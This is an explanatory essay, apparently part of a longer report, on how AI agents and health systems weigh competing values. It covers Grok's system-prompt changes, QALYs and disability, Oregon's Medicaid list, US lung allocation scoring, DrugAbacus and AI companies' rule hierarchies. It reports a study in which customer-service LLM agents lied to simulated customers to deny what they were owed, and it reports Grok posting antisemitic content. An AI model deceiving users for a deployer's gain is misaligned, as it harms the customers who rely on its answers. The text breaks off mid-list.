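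In July, xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic comments. Experts told Czopek that the instructions and the training material had probably both contributed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a code update and said it had removed the outdated code responsible. How much each cause contributed is still uncertain.

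The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). Even a model's owner may struggle to move all its answers in the intended direction. A version for businesses, which did not use those system prompts, gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

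### Agents that work against their users

A deployer could also set an agent to favour the company at the user's expense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a shopping agent with hidden instructions to prefer certain sellers, even when others charge less, is not working entirely for the user. It would therefore fall short of the duty of loyalty that human agents normally owe the people they represent.

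*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether models would go along with such a deployer. Eighteen models played customer-service agents handling refunds, insurance claims, debts and similar matters. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer was owed, so that they would not mistake ignorance for lying. They then gave the model either a business reason to deny the customer's claim or a direct instruction to deny it with a false explanation.

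With only the business reason, models lied in about a quarter of cases. With the instruction, they lied in about 69%. The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Lied with a business reason only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The ranges cover customers with different levels of trust in the agent. Trust hardly affected how often models lied, but it did affect how often their lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies told for a business reason succeeded about 18% of the time with wary customers and 58% with trusting ones. The customers were simulated, so these rates may not hold for real people.

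A deployer therefore might not have to ask for dishonesty. Some models become dishonest when the deployer puts enough emphasis on keeping the company's money. Others stay honest even when directly told to be dishonest, so the developer's training can protect users from the deployer's settings.

Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied 12 models with system prompts that favoured sponsored products. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option 45% of the time. This rate fell to 0% when users asked for a neutral comparison table, but only to 26% with the best rewrite of the system prompt. However, users have to suspect a problem before they think of asking for a table.

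Both studies show what models do under a deployer's pressure in tests. Neither shows how many real companies apply such pressure.

### Whether visible weights help

Visible settings are easier to both check and exploit. Because NICE publishes its severity cut-offs, a company knows which estimate would earn a higher weight. Publication also gave the ABPI a specific number to campaign against and let it keep its own count of how often NICE used that number. Only telling committees to "consider severity" would have denied companies a cut-off to aim for, but also left outsiders with far less to check.

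The Grok incidents show that a single sentence in a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers across a whole social network, and that one employee may be able to add it. But when the old prompts are available, reporters can run them again and measure the difference. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Publishing prompts reveals only changes to the prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected xAI had adjusted the model in some other way but had no proof. Users also could not see the reward weights behind the GPT-4o update and could judge the update only by how the model behaved.

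To trace such changes, a deployer needs to keep every version of its settings and repeat its tests after each change. Its software should also reject any change that a second person has not approved, because people can get around a written rule. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but whoever edited the prompt got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

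## Values that some hold should not be traded by weight

A record of every change can show whether somebody has manipulated a weight, but it does not help people who object to the weight itself, even if a health system sets it honestly. Disability organisations in the United States have objected to quality-of-life scores on these grounds since the early 1990s, and US law now limits how payers may use the scores.

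### The disability objection, step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. A year of life with a disability has a quality score below 1.
2. Extending a life produces QALYs equal to the years gained multiplied by that score.
3. The same extension therefore produces fewer QALYs for a disabled person than for someone in full health.
4. If the costs are equal, a health system that maximises QALYs gives the smaller gain lower priority.
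5. Disabled people have as strong a claim to stay alive as anyone else, so the system treats them unjustly.

Suppose a disability scores 0.6. This is realistic, since the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992) gives an example in which a disability that does not confine people to bed scores 0.59. A treatment that adds ten years of life then produces 6 QALYs for a patient with the disability and 10 for a patient in full health. If the treatment costs $600,000, the price per QALY is $100,000 for the disabled patient and $60,000 for the patient in full health. By the same calculation, saving five people with the disability counts the same as saving three people without it.

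Health agencies usually judge a treatment for a whole group of patients rather than choose between two individuals like this. The discount therefore matters most for diseases that leave people disabled even when treatment keeps them alive.

Some critics think the scores are too low. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with a Disability* (2019), a report by the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, attributes the low scores to widespread bias and false assumptions about disabled people's quality of life. Better surveys could correct that. If people with the disability rated their own lives at 0.9, the ten years would produce 9 QALYs. But someone who thinks every life has an equal claim to be saved will object to 9 as well as to 6.

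Defenders of the QALY reply, as defenders of the DALY did, that the score rates a state of health, not a person's worth. But once a system multiplies a patient's extra years by 0.6, that patient has a lower priority for survival, whatever the researchers intended.

A stronger reply, also familiar from the DALY dispute, is that valuing relief from a disability requires a scale too. If life with the disability scores 0.6, a cure is worth 0.4 QALYs a year, or 4 over ten years. Raising the score to 0.9 increases the value of ten extra years with the disability from 6 QALYs to 9, but cuts the value of the cure to 1. At a score of 1, the cure is worth nothing. ICER responded to the Council's report by saying that throwing out these measures would "reject patients' lived experience". This reply shows that a health system needs some scale for improvements in health, but not that it must use the same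 scale to value survival.

Defenders also argue that dropping the score would only hide the tradeoff. A system with a fixed budget favours some patients over others whether or not it publishes a score. Oregon's experience supports this, because the state ranked treatments both with and without quality scores.

### Oregon's ranked list

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died later that year. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes how John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, responded. He wanted to insure everyone below the poverty line and cover the cost by dropping the least effective treatments. A 1989 law created an 11-member commission to rank treatments by importance.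 The legislature would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go.

The commission began with a formula that ranked treatments by their cost per QALY.

The quality scores came from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, who rated symptoms and limitations from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"). Doctors estimated how each treatment would change a patient's condition.

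The commission produced its first list in 1990 and soon abandoned it. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (DiPrete and Coffman, 2007) reports that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. According to *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* (Baker, 1999), dental caps for broken teeth ranked nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the mother.

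In an invented example, a dental cap costs $40 and produces 0.1 QALYs, while an operation costs $4,200 and produces 10.5. Both cost $400 per QALY, so they rank equally. The physician David Eddy defended the method by pointing out that the choice was between one operation and 105 caps. He thought that some critics had overlooked the cost, and that anyone who already knew the right order did not need the analysis.

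DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, concluded that such a formula cannot show how important it is to treat a condition at all. The formula counted the size of each benefit, but it also let many small benefits together equal the value of one life. The commissioners rejected the list, which suggests they did not accept this trade-off.

Poor data may also explain some of the odd results. Haas and Hall (1992), in *The Oregon Plan*, point out that the benefit of an operation such as a heart bypass depends on the patient's age and the extent of the disease, so one figure for all patients means little. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's rankings with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found a correlation of −0.08 for the 1990 list, so the formula had failed even to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness,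 as it was meant to. The correlation was 0.39 for the 1991 list, which did not use the formula.

To make the 1991 list, the commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories, such as maternity care and treatments that prevent death with full recovery. It ranked the categories by judgement, drawing on public meetings where only 5% of attendees were Medicaid recipients. Within each category, it ranked treatments by expected benefit, still using the survey scores, and then moved many by hand. Commission staff thought they had moved about a quarter, but the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. The office's report is among the documents in Terdal (2024), *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The legislature agreed to fund the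 first 587 pairs on the list.

### The federal rejection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused in August 1992, saying that the list was based in substantial part on valuing disabled people's lives less than others'. That would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had taken effect the month before.

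HHS objected to the telephone survey because people without a disability tend to underrate life with one. The commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem considered it less severe than people who had not did. Oregon argued that the survey had little influence, but by its own analysis, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

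HHS also criticised the changes made by hand because the commissioners had considered "quality of life" and "ability to function", so giving up the formula had not removed the problem. HHS separately objected that the list covered liver transplants for other forms of cirrhosis but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol.

Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable" and reports that some Oregonians suspected a political motive, since President George H. W. Bush was about to campaign for re-election. The commission dropped the survey and re-ranked the items by a different method, but 85% kept almost the same rank. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993. It began in February 1994 and added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid in its first three years.

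The change had drawbacks. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal officials would accept only two factors: whether a treatment prevents death, and its cost. The commissioners' own judgement then mattered more, which made any bias harder to find. Robert Kaplan, who developed the quality scale, was angry because the new method discounted treatments that help disabled people without saving their lives or fully curing them.

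Oregon returned to weights in 2008 with a list that gave each category a weight from 1 to 100 and multiplied it by points for factors such as suffering and lost years of healthy life. A treatment could get up to five extra points if it served vulnerable groups, including people with debilitating illnesses. The formula also multiplied the result by effectiveness, so a treatment with no effect scored zero.

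In 2024, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1508* banned QALYs from the ranking, according to Terdal, who had campaigned for the change. The list itself is now losing its role. The Oregon Health Authority reported in April 2026 that the federal government requires the state to phase out the waiver behind the list by 1 January 2027.

### What US law forbids in 2026

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from using a QALY as a threshold to decide coverage or payment. The Act also bars a research institute it created from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care. The ban extends to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. Medicare therefore cannot refuse a treatment because it costs more than, say, $100,000 per QALY.

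The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars organisations that receive HHS funding, such as hospitals and state Medicaid programmes, from denying disabled people equal access to care by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". For example, a Medicaid programme could not count ten extra years of life as six because a patient is disabled, then refuse the treatment for that reason. The wording covers only life extension, so it appears to allow quality scores that compare how well treatments relieve symptoms. In a letter to HHS, the patient group AAFA (2023) and its co-signatories supported the rule but noted that the 2010 law is not limited to life extension.

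The rule survived a 2026 court case that removed other parts of the same regulations. On 23 September, a federal judge struck down the community integration requirements, which concern disabled people's right to receive services outside institutions (AAPD, 2026). The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) confirms that the settlement did not change the rest of the 2024 regulations. But the government had declined to defend its own rules, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026), so the value-assessment rule may depend on who is in office. The Medicare ban is more secure because it is in a statute that only Congress can repeal.

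### Counting every added year equally

ICER also reports a measure called the equal value of life years gained (evLYG). It gives each added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's health. ICER uses about 0.85, close to the average quality score of the general population. The table shows the effect on ten extra years if a payer will spend up to $100,000 per unit of benefit:

| Patients | QALYs gained | Most the payer would spend | evLYG | Most the payer would spend |
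|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability scored at 0.6 | 6 | $600,000 | 8.5 | $850,000 |
| In full health | 10 | $1,000,000 | 8.5 | $850,000 |

The gap disappears because the measure values disabled patients' extra years more and the other patients' extra years less. Improvements during the years patients would have lived anyway can still count through an ordinary quality score.

The measure does not count differences in quality during the added years. If a new drug also relieved the disabled patients' pain and raised their score from 0.6 to 0.8 during those ten years, the gain would rise from 6 QALYs to 8, but the evLYG would stay at 8.5. The evLYG can also favour a treatment that patients would reject. Suppose one drug adds ten years with side effects so bad that patients score their health at 0.3, while another adds eight years at 0.8. The first drug has the higher evLYG (8.5 against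 6.8), although the second provides more QALYs (6.4 against 3).

Reporting both figures shows a committee where they differ. DREDF's *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using the QALY breaks the law even in combination with evLYG. The National Council on Disability (2021) recommends MCDA as a nondiscriminatory alternative for payers. Whether MCDA avoids discrimination depends on the criteria they choose, since a criterion such as "ability to function" would bring back the problem HHS found in Oregon's manual changes.

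### A low weight, an infinite weight and a constraint

A constraint can rule out a reason as well as an outcome. The 2024 rule, for example, stops payers from using one reason for refusing care, but it does not require them to give disabled people's lives a higher weight. They can still turn down a treatment that does not work.

Giving a value an infinite weight has different effects. Take an agent that handles medical records:

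| Situation | Low weight on privacy | Infinite weight on privacy | Constraint: never deliberately disclose a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing one record would save 1,000 hours | Discloses it | Refuses | Refuses |
| 100 hours of checks would cut the risk of a leak from 1% to 0.9% | Skips the checks | Does the checks | May skip the checks |
| Disclosing one record would stop another agent from leaking ten | Discloses it | Discloses it | Refuses |

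Giving a value a very large weight makes an agent too cautious, and an infinite weight takes that caution to its extreme. A constraint instead forbids certain options and lets the agent use its other values to choose among the rest.

The last row shows the ethical disagreement most clearly. If leaks are bad, allowing ten to avoid one seems perverse. But the philosopher Robert Nozick defended limits on such trades in 1974, calling them "side constraints". On this view, the patient whose record the agent would disclose has a claim not to be used for other people's benefit without consent. The agent also has a practical reason to refuse, since it may be wrong about the other leak, and an attacker could invent one to obtain the record.

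### Whether every value has a rate of exchange

Some philosophers argue that certain values do not fit on one numeric scale. In her work on hard choices, Ruth Chang uses a test that could apply to AI assistants. Suppose one assistant saves its user four hours a week but reads all their private messages, while another saves one hour and reads none. After careful thought, the user judges neither to be better. If the two were exactly equal, saving five more minutes would make the first one better. The user may still not prefer it, which would mean the two were not equal.

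Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that people can still compare them, but not by giving each a number and seeing which is higher. Critics answer that the user may be unsure which assistant is better, or that "better" is too vague a word to settle close cases. Chang thinks people can resolve a hard choice by committing themselves to one option, for example by becoming someone who guards their privacy. If that is right, an agent that picks a weight without telling the user takes over a decision that belongs to the user.

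The opposing argument is that any consistent set of choices implies a rate of exchange, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose that on Monday a manager lets an agent expose 8 records to save an hour, but on Tuesday refuses to let it expose 4 similar records to save an hour. Reversing both decisions would have saved the same amount of time and exposed 4 fewer records. Avoiding such waste requires applying roughly the same rate each time. This is also the best argument for a cost-effectiveness threshold, because a health system that pays very different prices for the same benefit could produce more health with the same money.

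The argument is convincing when the losses are alike and fall on the same people. If Monday's records belong to one client and Tuesday's to another, reversing the decisions also moves the harm from one client to the other, and the total does not show whether that is fair. Consistency also does not require an exact rate, since a manager can accept 3 records an hour and refuse 8 without deciding on the rates in between.

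A strict constraint is also consistent, although it implies no finite exchange rate. Supporters of exchange rates reply that nobody avoids every risk. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a medical record to save a minute seems to value the record's privacy at no more than a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours. But this treats a small risk of accidental exposure as a scaled-down version of deliberate disclosure. Defenders of constraints reject that comparison, and most people would probably agree that sending a record through a secure system differs morally from selling it.

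### Privacy, honesty and safety in an agent

For an AI agent, these arguments support treating different parts of the same value differently. A weight suits the privacy of a user's own diary, because the losses are usually small and the user can consent to them. The case for a constraint is stronger when an agent would deliberately disclose other people's medical records, since those people have not consented. The agent also needs a numerical limit on the risk of accidental leaks.

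Similarly, how much an agent volunteers can be adjustable, but whether it states falsehoods should not be. Some of the customer-service agents lied solely for business reasons. If honesty were another weight, a large enough refund could justify a lie, and customers could not know which answers to trust. A ban on stating falsehoods need not conflict with privacy. When somebody asks whether a colleague is in hospital, the agent can decline to discuss anyone's health, but it must do so every time, because declining only when there is something to hide would give away the answer.

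Almost every action carries some risk, so safety cannot mean banning all risk. A designer can instead forbid particular acts, such as deleting a company's backups without approval, and cap the risk of everything else.

Constraints can also harm the people they are meant to protect, a complaint Kaplan made about Oregon's revised list. A ban on sharing medical information would stop an agent from telling a paramedic about its user's penicillin allergy. The designer can add an exception for emergencies, but must then decide how serious an emergency has to be to qualify.

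## Two health tools that let the public move the weights

A designer who has set limits on some values still has to weigh the others against each other. Two American health projects let the public try this. A score has ranked patients waiting for donated lungs since March 2023, and before it took effect, anyone could change its weights on a website and see how the ranking changed. DrugAbacus, a website launched in 2015, let visitors set the value of a cancer drug's features and compare the resulting price with the actual price.

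### How the lung score ranks patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. When lungs become available, software ranks the patients who could use them, and a local organ procurement organisation offers the lungs in that order.

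Until 2023, the software sorted patients into 36 classes, largely by distance, and compared medical need only within a class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain the problem to the OPTN's board: a very ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not overtake a healthier one 249 miles away. The new composite allocation score is an additive model with a maximum of 100 points. The OPTN changed its weights in May 2026:

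| Attribute | Maximum points from 2023 | Maximum points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height, if they make matching hard | 5 each | 4.7 each |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
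| Placement efficiency (distance between the hospitals) | 10 | 15 |

Each attribute has its own scale. If a patient can expect to live *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant, and *s* of the 1,826 days after one, the 2023 weights give:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 25 × *s* / 1,826

The urgency scale is curved, so a drop from 20 expected days to 10 adds 2.0 points, while a drop from 310 to 300 adds 0.16. The survival scale is linear, so points are easy to convert into years of expected survival after the transplant. For example, the 20 points for being under 18 count as much as four extra years.

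Suppose a type O donor's lungs could go to either of two adults who are equal on every attribute not shown here. These are their points under the rules in force from late 2023 to May 2026:

| | Patient 800 nautical miles away | Patient 40 nautical miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (100 days; 180 days) | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Survival after transplant (1,300 days; 1,500 days) | 17.8 | 20.5 |
| Blood type (O; A) | 5.0 | 0.3 |
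| Distance | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **40.2** | **35.1** |

The distant patient gets the first offer. The old rules would have put the nearby patient first because of distance alone.

### How the committee reached its weights

The OPTN's lung committee started with the weights implied by the old rules. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) estimated these weights by finding the point values that best reproduced 6,466 rankings the old system had generated for adult donors in 2018. A patient gained 0.040 points for each point on the old 100-point medical score and lost 0.007 for each nautical mile from the donor. An extra 25 points on the medical score therefore counted as much as being 143 nautical miles closer.

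Multiplying each attribute's rate by its full range gives its weight. Proximity made up 81% of the total, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%. Weights always depend on the scale, and distances in the data ran up to 4,415 nautical miles. If the scale had stopped at 1,000, the same rates would have given proximity about 48%.

The implied weights are also only an approximation. They produced rankings that correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, but no weight can fully reproduce a hard boundary at 250 miles. The weights describe the effect of the rules and don't show that anyone wanted proximity to dominate.

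To find out what people did want, the committee used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Participants compare criteria two at a time, and software finds the weights that best fit their answers. Someone who thinks urgency matters twice as much as distance, and being a child matters three times as much as distance, gets weights of 1/3 for urgency, 1/2 for being a child and 1/6 for distance. If the same person then rates urgency and being a child as equal, the software can measure the inconsistency. The comparisons are easy to make, but unlike swing weighting, AHP does not require telling people how large a change in each criterion they are judging.

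The OPTN invited patients, transplant professionals, health administrators and the interested public to take part, and 196 people had responded by October 2020. They were volunteers, and the OPTN reached them mainly through its website, its meetings and emails to transplant and patient groups. Overall, they favoured children, survival before and after a transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match. Efficient placement and previous donors ranked lower, except among respondents connected with organ procurement organisations, which place the organs.

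The participants' written comments also changed the score. Some objected that one year was too short for judging survival after a transplant, and the committee extended it to five. About 90% of patients survive the first year, so the shorter measure hardly distinguished between them. However, predictions over five years are weak. The model's accuracy score was 59.3%, where guessing would get 50%, and a quarter of the total score depended on its predictions.

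The committee then had ten sets of weights simulated. These results come from the second round:

| Rules | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Efficiency 10%, urgency equal to later survival | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| Efficiency 20%, urgency equal to later survival | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
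| Efficiency 10%, urgency twice later survival | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

The committee chose the second row. It had tested equal weights for urgency and later survival because the AHP results supported them, but doubling the weight on urgency led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. People who compare the two criteria in the abstract cannot know how their answer will affect the number of deaths.

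Researchers from MIT and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that then ran the OPTN, built a dashboard for UNOS that worked in the opposite direction. Users set targets, such as a limit on travel distance, and an algorithm found weights to meet them. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the dashboard and argues that outcomes are easier to debate than weights. Its analysis also suggested a 10% weight for efficiency, because lower weights made lungs travel further without saving many more lives, and deaths rose quickly at higher weights.

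The public dashboard was simpler. It let visitors change parts of the policy and see how sample patients moved up or down the list. This showed who would gain from a different weight, but not how many people would die nationally. It is unclear how many people used the dashboard or whether it led the committee to change anything.

### Results, and an error over blood type

OPTN figures show that the transplant rate was 16% higher one year after the launch. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, although gaps remained for patients with type O blood or high immune sensitivity. *An early nationwide analysis on the continuous distribution of lung-involved multiorgan transplantation* (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026) found higher transplant rates for people who needed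 lungs and another organ, but no significant change in their waiting-list mortality. All this evidence compares periods before and after the launch, so other changes in transplant care may explain part of the improvement.

The simulation had predicted a median distance of 353 nautical miles. In the first three months it was 344, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Total transplants increased, but transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276.

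Type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can normally accept only type O lungs. The old rules generally gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor (OPTN, 2023). The new score dropped that priority and instead gave points for being hard to match, but it gave few to patients who were only moderately hard to match. Under the score's formula for immune sensitivity, a patient who can accept half of all donors gets only about 0.45 of the 5 available points. The simulation had not screened out donors with incompatible blood types, which presumably made type O patients look better off than they would be.

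The OPTN discovered the error in July 2023 and corrected the points on 27 September. Type O patients now received all 5 points. The weight on blood type was still 5%, but having type O blood went from being worth about a month of expected survival after a transplant to being worth a year. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that transplants for type O patients rose in the next three months. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) complained that the public had only 14 days to comment on the correction.

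### The emergency change of 2026

Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip patients on the list, for example to place an organ before it becomes unusable. In October 2025, HRSA linked a rise in skipping to the new score, which had spread offers across more distant hospitals. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

The lung committee wanted to leave the weights unchanged. Skipping was already declining, and 12 members voted on 17 November to keep monitoring it, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025). Asked for a fallback, nine members chose to raise the weight on efficiency to 15% with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained. The board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure three days later, by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025), and it took effect in May 2026.

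In simulations, the change shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and short patients and children appeared likely to receive slightly fewer transplants. Short patients already have less access to lungs, which particularly affects women.

The two patients in the example swap places under the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), with the nearby patient now scoring 38.5 and the distant one 37.5. Most of the change comes from the new scale, which readers could easily miss if the announcement says only that efficiency has gone from 10% to 15%. With the old scale, the higher weight would have increased the nearby patient's advantage on distance from 2.3 points to about 3.5, and the distant patient would still have come first. With the new scale as well, the advantage is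 8.0 points.

HRSA had a serious reason to act, because published weights do not protect a patient whom the procurement organisation skips. But one committee member argued that the delays came from the offer process. Each hospital has 30 minutes to consider each of its patients, so working through 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, wherever the patients are. If that is right, giving distance more weight would not address the cause of the delays. ISHLT (2026) strongly opposed the change, arguing that lung patients were being skipped no more often than before by the time the board voted, and that the OPTN had not completed the modelling its own committee requested.

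The emergency rule expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026, and HRSA's late-November list of OPTN news included no final decision. The extension to other organs has stalled. Committees had been developing scores for kidneys and pancreases since 2021, but HRSA's *A Year in Review* confirms that the agency told the OPTN to pause this work until it had dealt with skipping.

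### DrugAbacus

Peter Bach, a physician at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, launched DrugAbacus in June 2015 with the consultancy Real Endpoints (BioCentury, 2015). It covered 54 cancer drugs, according to Managed Care's *Tools for Taking the Measure of Cancer Drugs*. Visitors weighted eight elements of value, including side effects and, according to In Vivo's *DrugAbacus Gains Money, Sophistication*, the price of a year of life, the drug's novelty and the cost of developing it. The site then calculated a price and showed it beside the market price.

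In a simplified example, a drug adds half a year of life and costs $100,000. A visitor who values a year of life at $120,000 and takes off 20% for side effects gets a price of $48,000 and concludes that the drug is badly overpriced. Another visitor who makes the same deduction but values a year at $300,000 gets $120,000 and considers the drug good value.

The best-known results suggested that prices were far too high. Blincyto, a leukaemia drug, cost $64,260 a month, while AJMC's *Value Based Calculator Estimates How Much Cancer Drugs Should Really Cost* gave the tool's suggested price as $12,612. That figure must reflect one group of settings, since a visitor who chose different ones could have reached a different price. The result of a site's default settings can easily become the published answer.

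Within days of the launch, the Center for Medicine in the Public Interest, a policy group, questioned the calculator's accuracy and usefulness (*Interactive calculator shows real value of cancer drugs*, PharmacoEcon Outcomes News, 2015). In a panel discussion published by AJMC, Ted Okon objected that Bach had left out a dial for the place of treatment. Visitors could reweight the eight elements but not add others, so Bach's team still decided which values counted.

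Bach presented the tool as a way to bring value into discussions of price, and The Hospitalist's *New online tool helps estimate ‘true’ drug cost* describes it as a proof of principle. The tool later received a $4.7 million grant and added separate prices for different uses of the same drug. It is unclear how long the site remained in use, or whether any insurer or manufacturer used it to set a price.

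### A common answer and private answers

DrugAbacus was probably easier to understand, because most people can judge a price more readily than a score of 40.2. But its visitors could raise the value of a year of life without giving anything up or seeing which other patients would lose care as a result, much as social media users could raise every slider they liked. On the lung dashboard, moving one patient up the list pushed another down, so users could always see the trade-off in a choice of weights.

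The lung score also has a stronger claim to authority because one body fixed the weights after publishing its evidence and inviting comments, and patients know whom to hold responsible. The emergency change weakened that claim, since the board overrode its specialists and asked for comments only afterwards. Even so, publishing the formula let opponents make exact objections. On the OPTN comment page, Neeraj Sinha complained that points for type O blood had fallen from 5 to 4.7222, and that nobody had modelled the combined effect of three successive changes to the blood type rules. DrugAbacus needed less authority because it decided nothing, but that also left a visitor who disliked the real price with no decision to appeal.

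The two tools differ most in how errors can be corrected. A mistake in the lung score affected everyone at once, which made it visible. The OPTN could compare transplants before and after the launch, find the shortfall for type O patients and change the points within seven months. DrugAbacus produced no such evidence, because a visitor's private price had no measurable effect. Agents with individually chosen weights fall between the two, because their settings have real effects but can differ from user to user. A deployer will find a harmful setting only if it records which weights each agent used and compares the results across users.

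## Which settings deployers and users should control

The leading AI companies publish rules that separate behaviour only the company can change from behaviour deployers and users can adjust. People make most of those adjustments in words, and the companies do not offer the public anything like the lung dashboard.

### What companies allow in late 2026

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over those of deployers, which it calls developers, and deployers' take priority over those of users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes rules of different strength:

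| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Only OpenAI |
| Default that needs an explicit instruction | Objectivity | Deployers and users, if they ask for the change |
| Default that adapts | Tone | Deployers and users, and the model may also infer what they want |

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. The new version puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information as a purpose of the hard rules. It also lets users explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, such as unnecessary file deletions. Mowshowitz regrets that change, although it may make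 little practical difference given what users could already authorise.

The five values often conflict, and OpenAI gives none of them a weight. Its guidance on side effects lists considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises, that the model should balance against finishing the task quickly. An agent could arguably follow that guidance whether it spent a minute or an hour on checks. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. That is hard to answer when OpenAI hasn't specified how much each value or consideration should count.

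Anthropic sets out its rules for its model Claude in a document it calls a constitution, which it replaced with a much longer version in January 2026. Some limits are fixed, such as a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026). Within these limits, deployers can adjust Claude's defaults, and users can adjust them further where the deployer allows it. Deployers may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Anthropic offers rules of thumb for conflicts between helpfulness and other values. The law professor Yuval Shany praises the constitution's openness, but notes that the document generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of deployers and users (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

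Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking determines what an agent should do when a rule blocks its task, but not how much thoroughness it should give up for speed when both are allowed.

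In these companies' main products, the closest setting to a value weight is how fast the model responds or how much it reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* lists speed options and conversation settings, and deployers can set a model's reasoning effort to named levels such as low or high. Some model interfaces also have a numeric "temperature" setting, but it controls how random the wording is. Numeric weights on values appear mostly in research prototypes, such as the 19 sliders for social media feeds, although a smaller product may well offer them.

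### The argument for user control

The case for letting users set an agent's tradeoffs depends on four premises:

1. People differ in the tradeoffs they want.
2. The user bears the result.
3. The setting does what it says.
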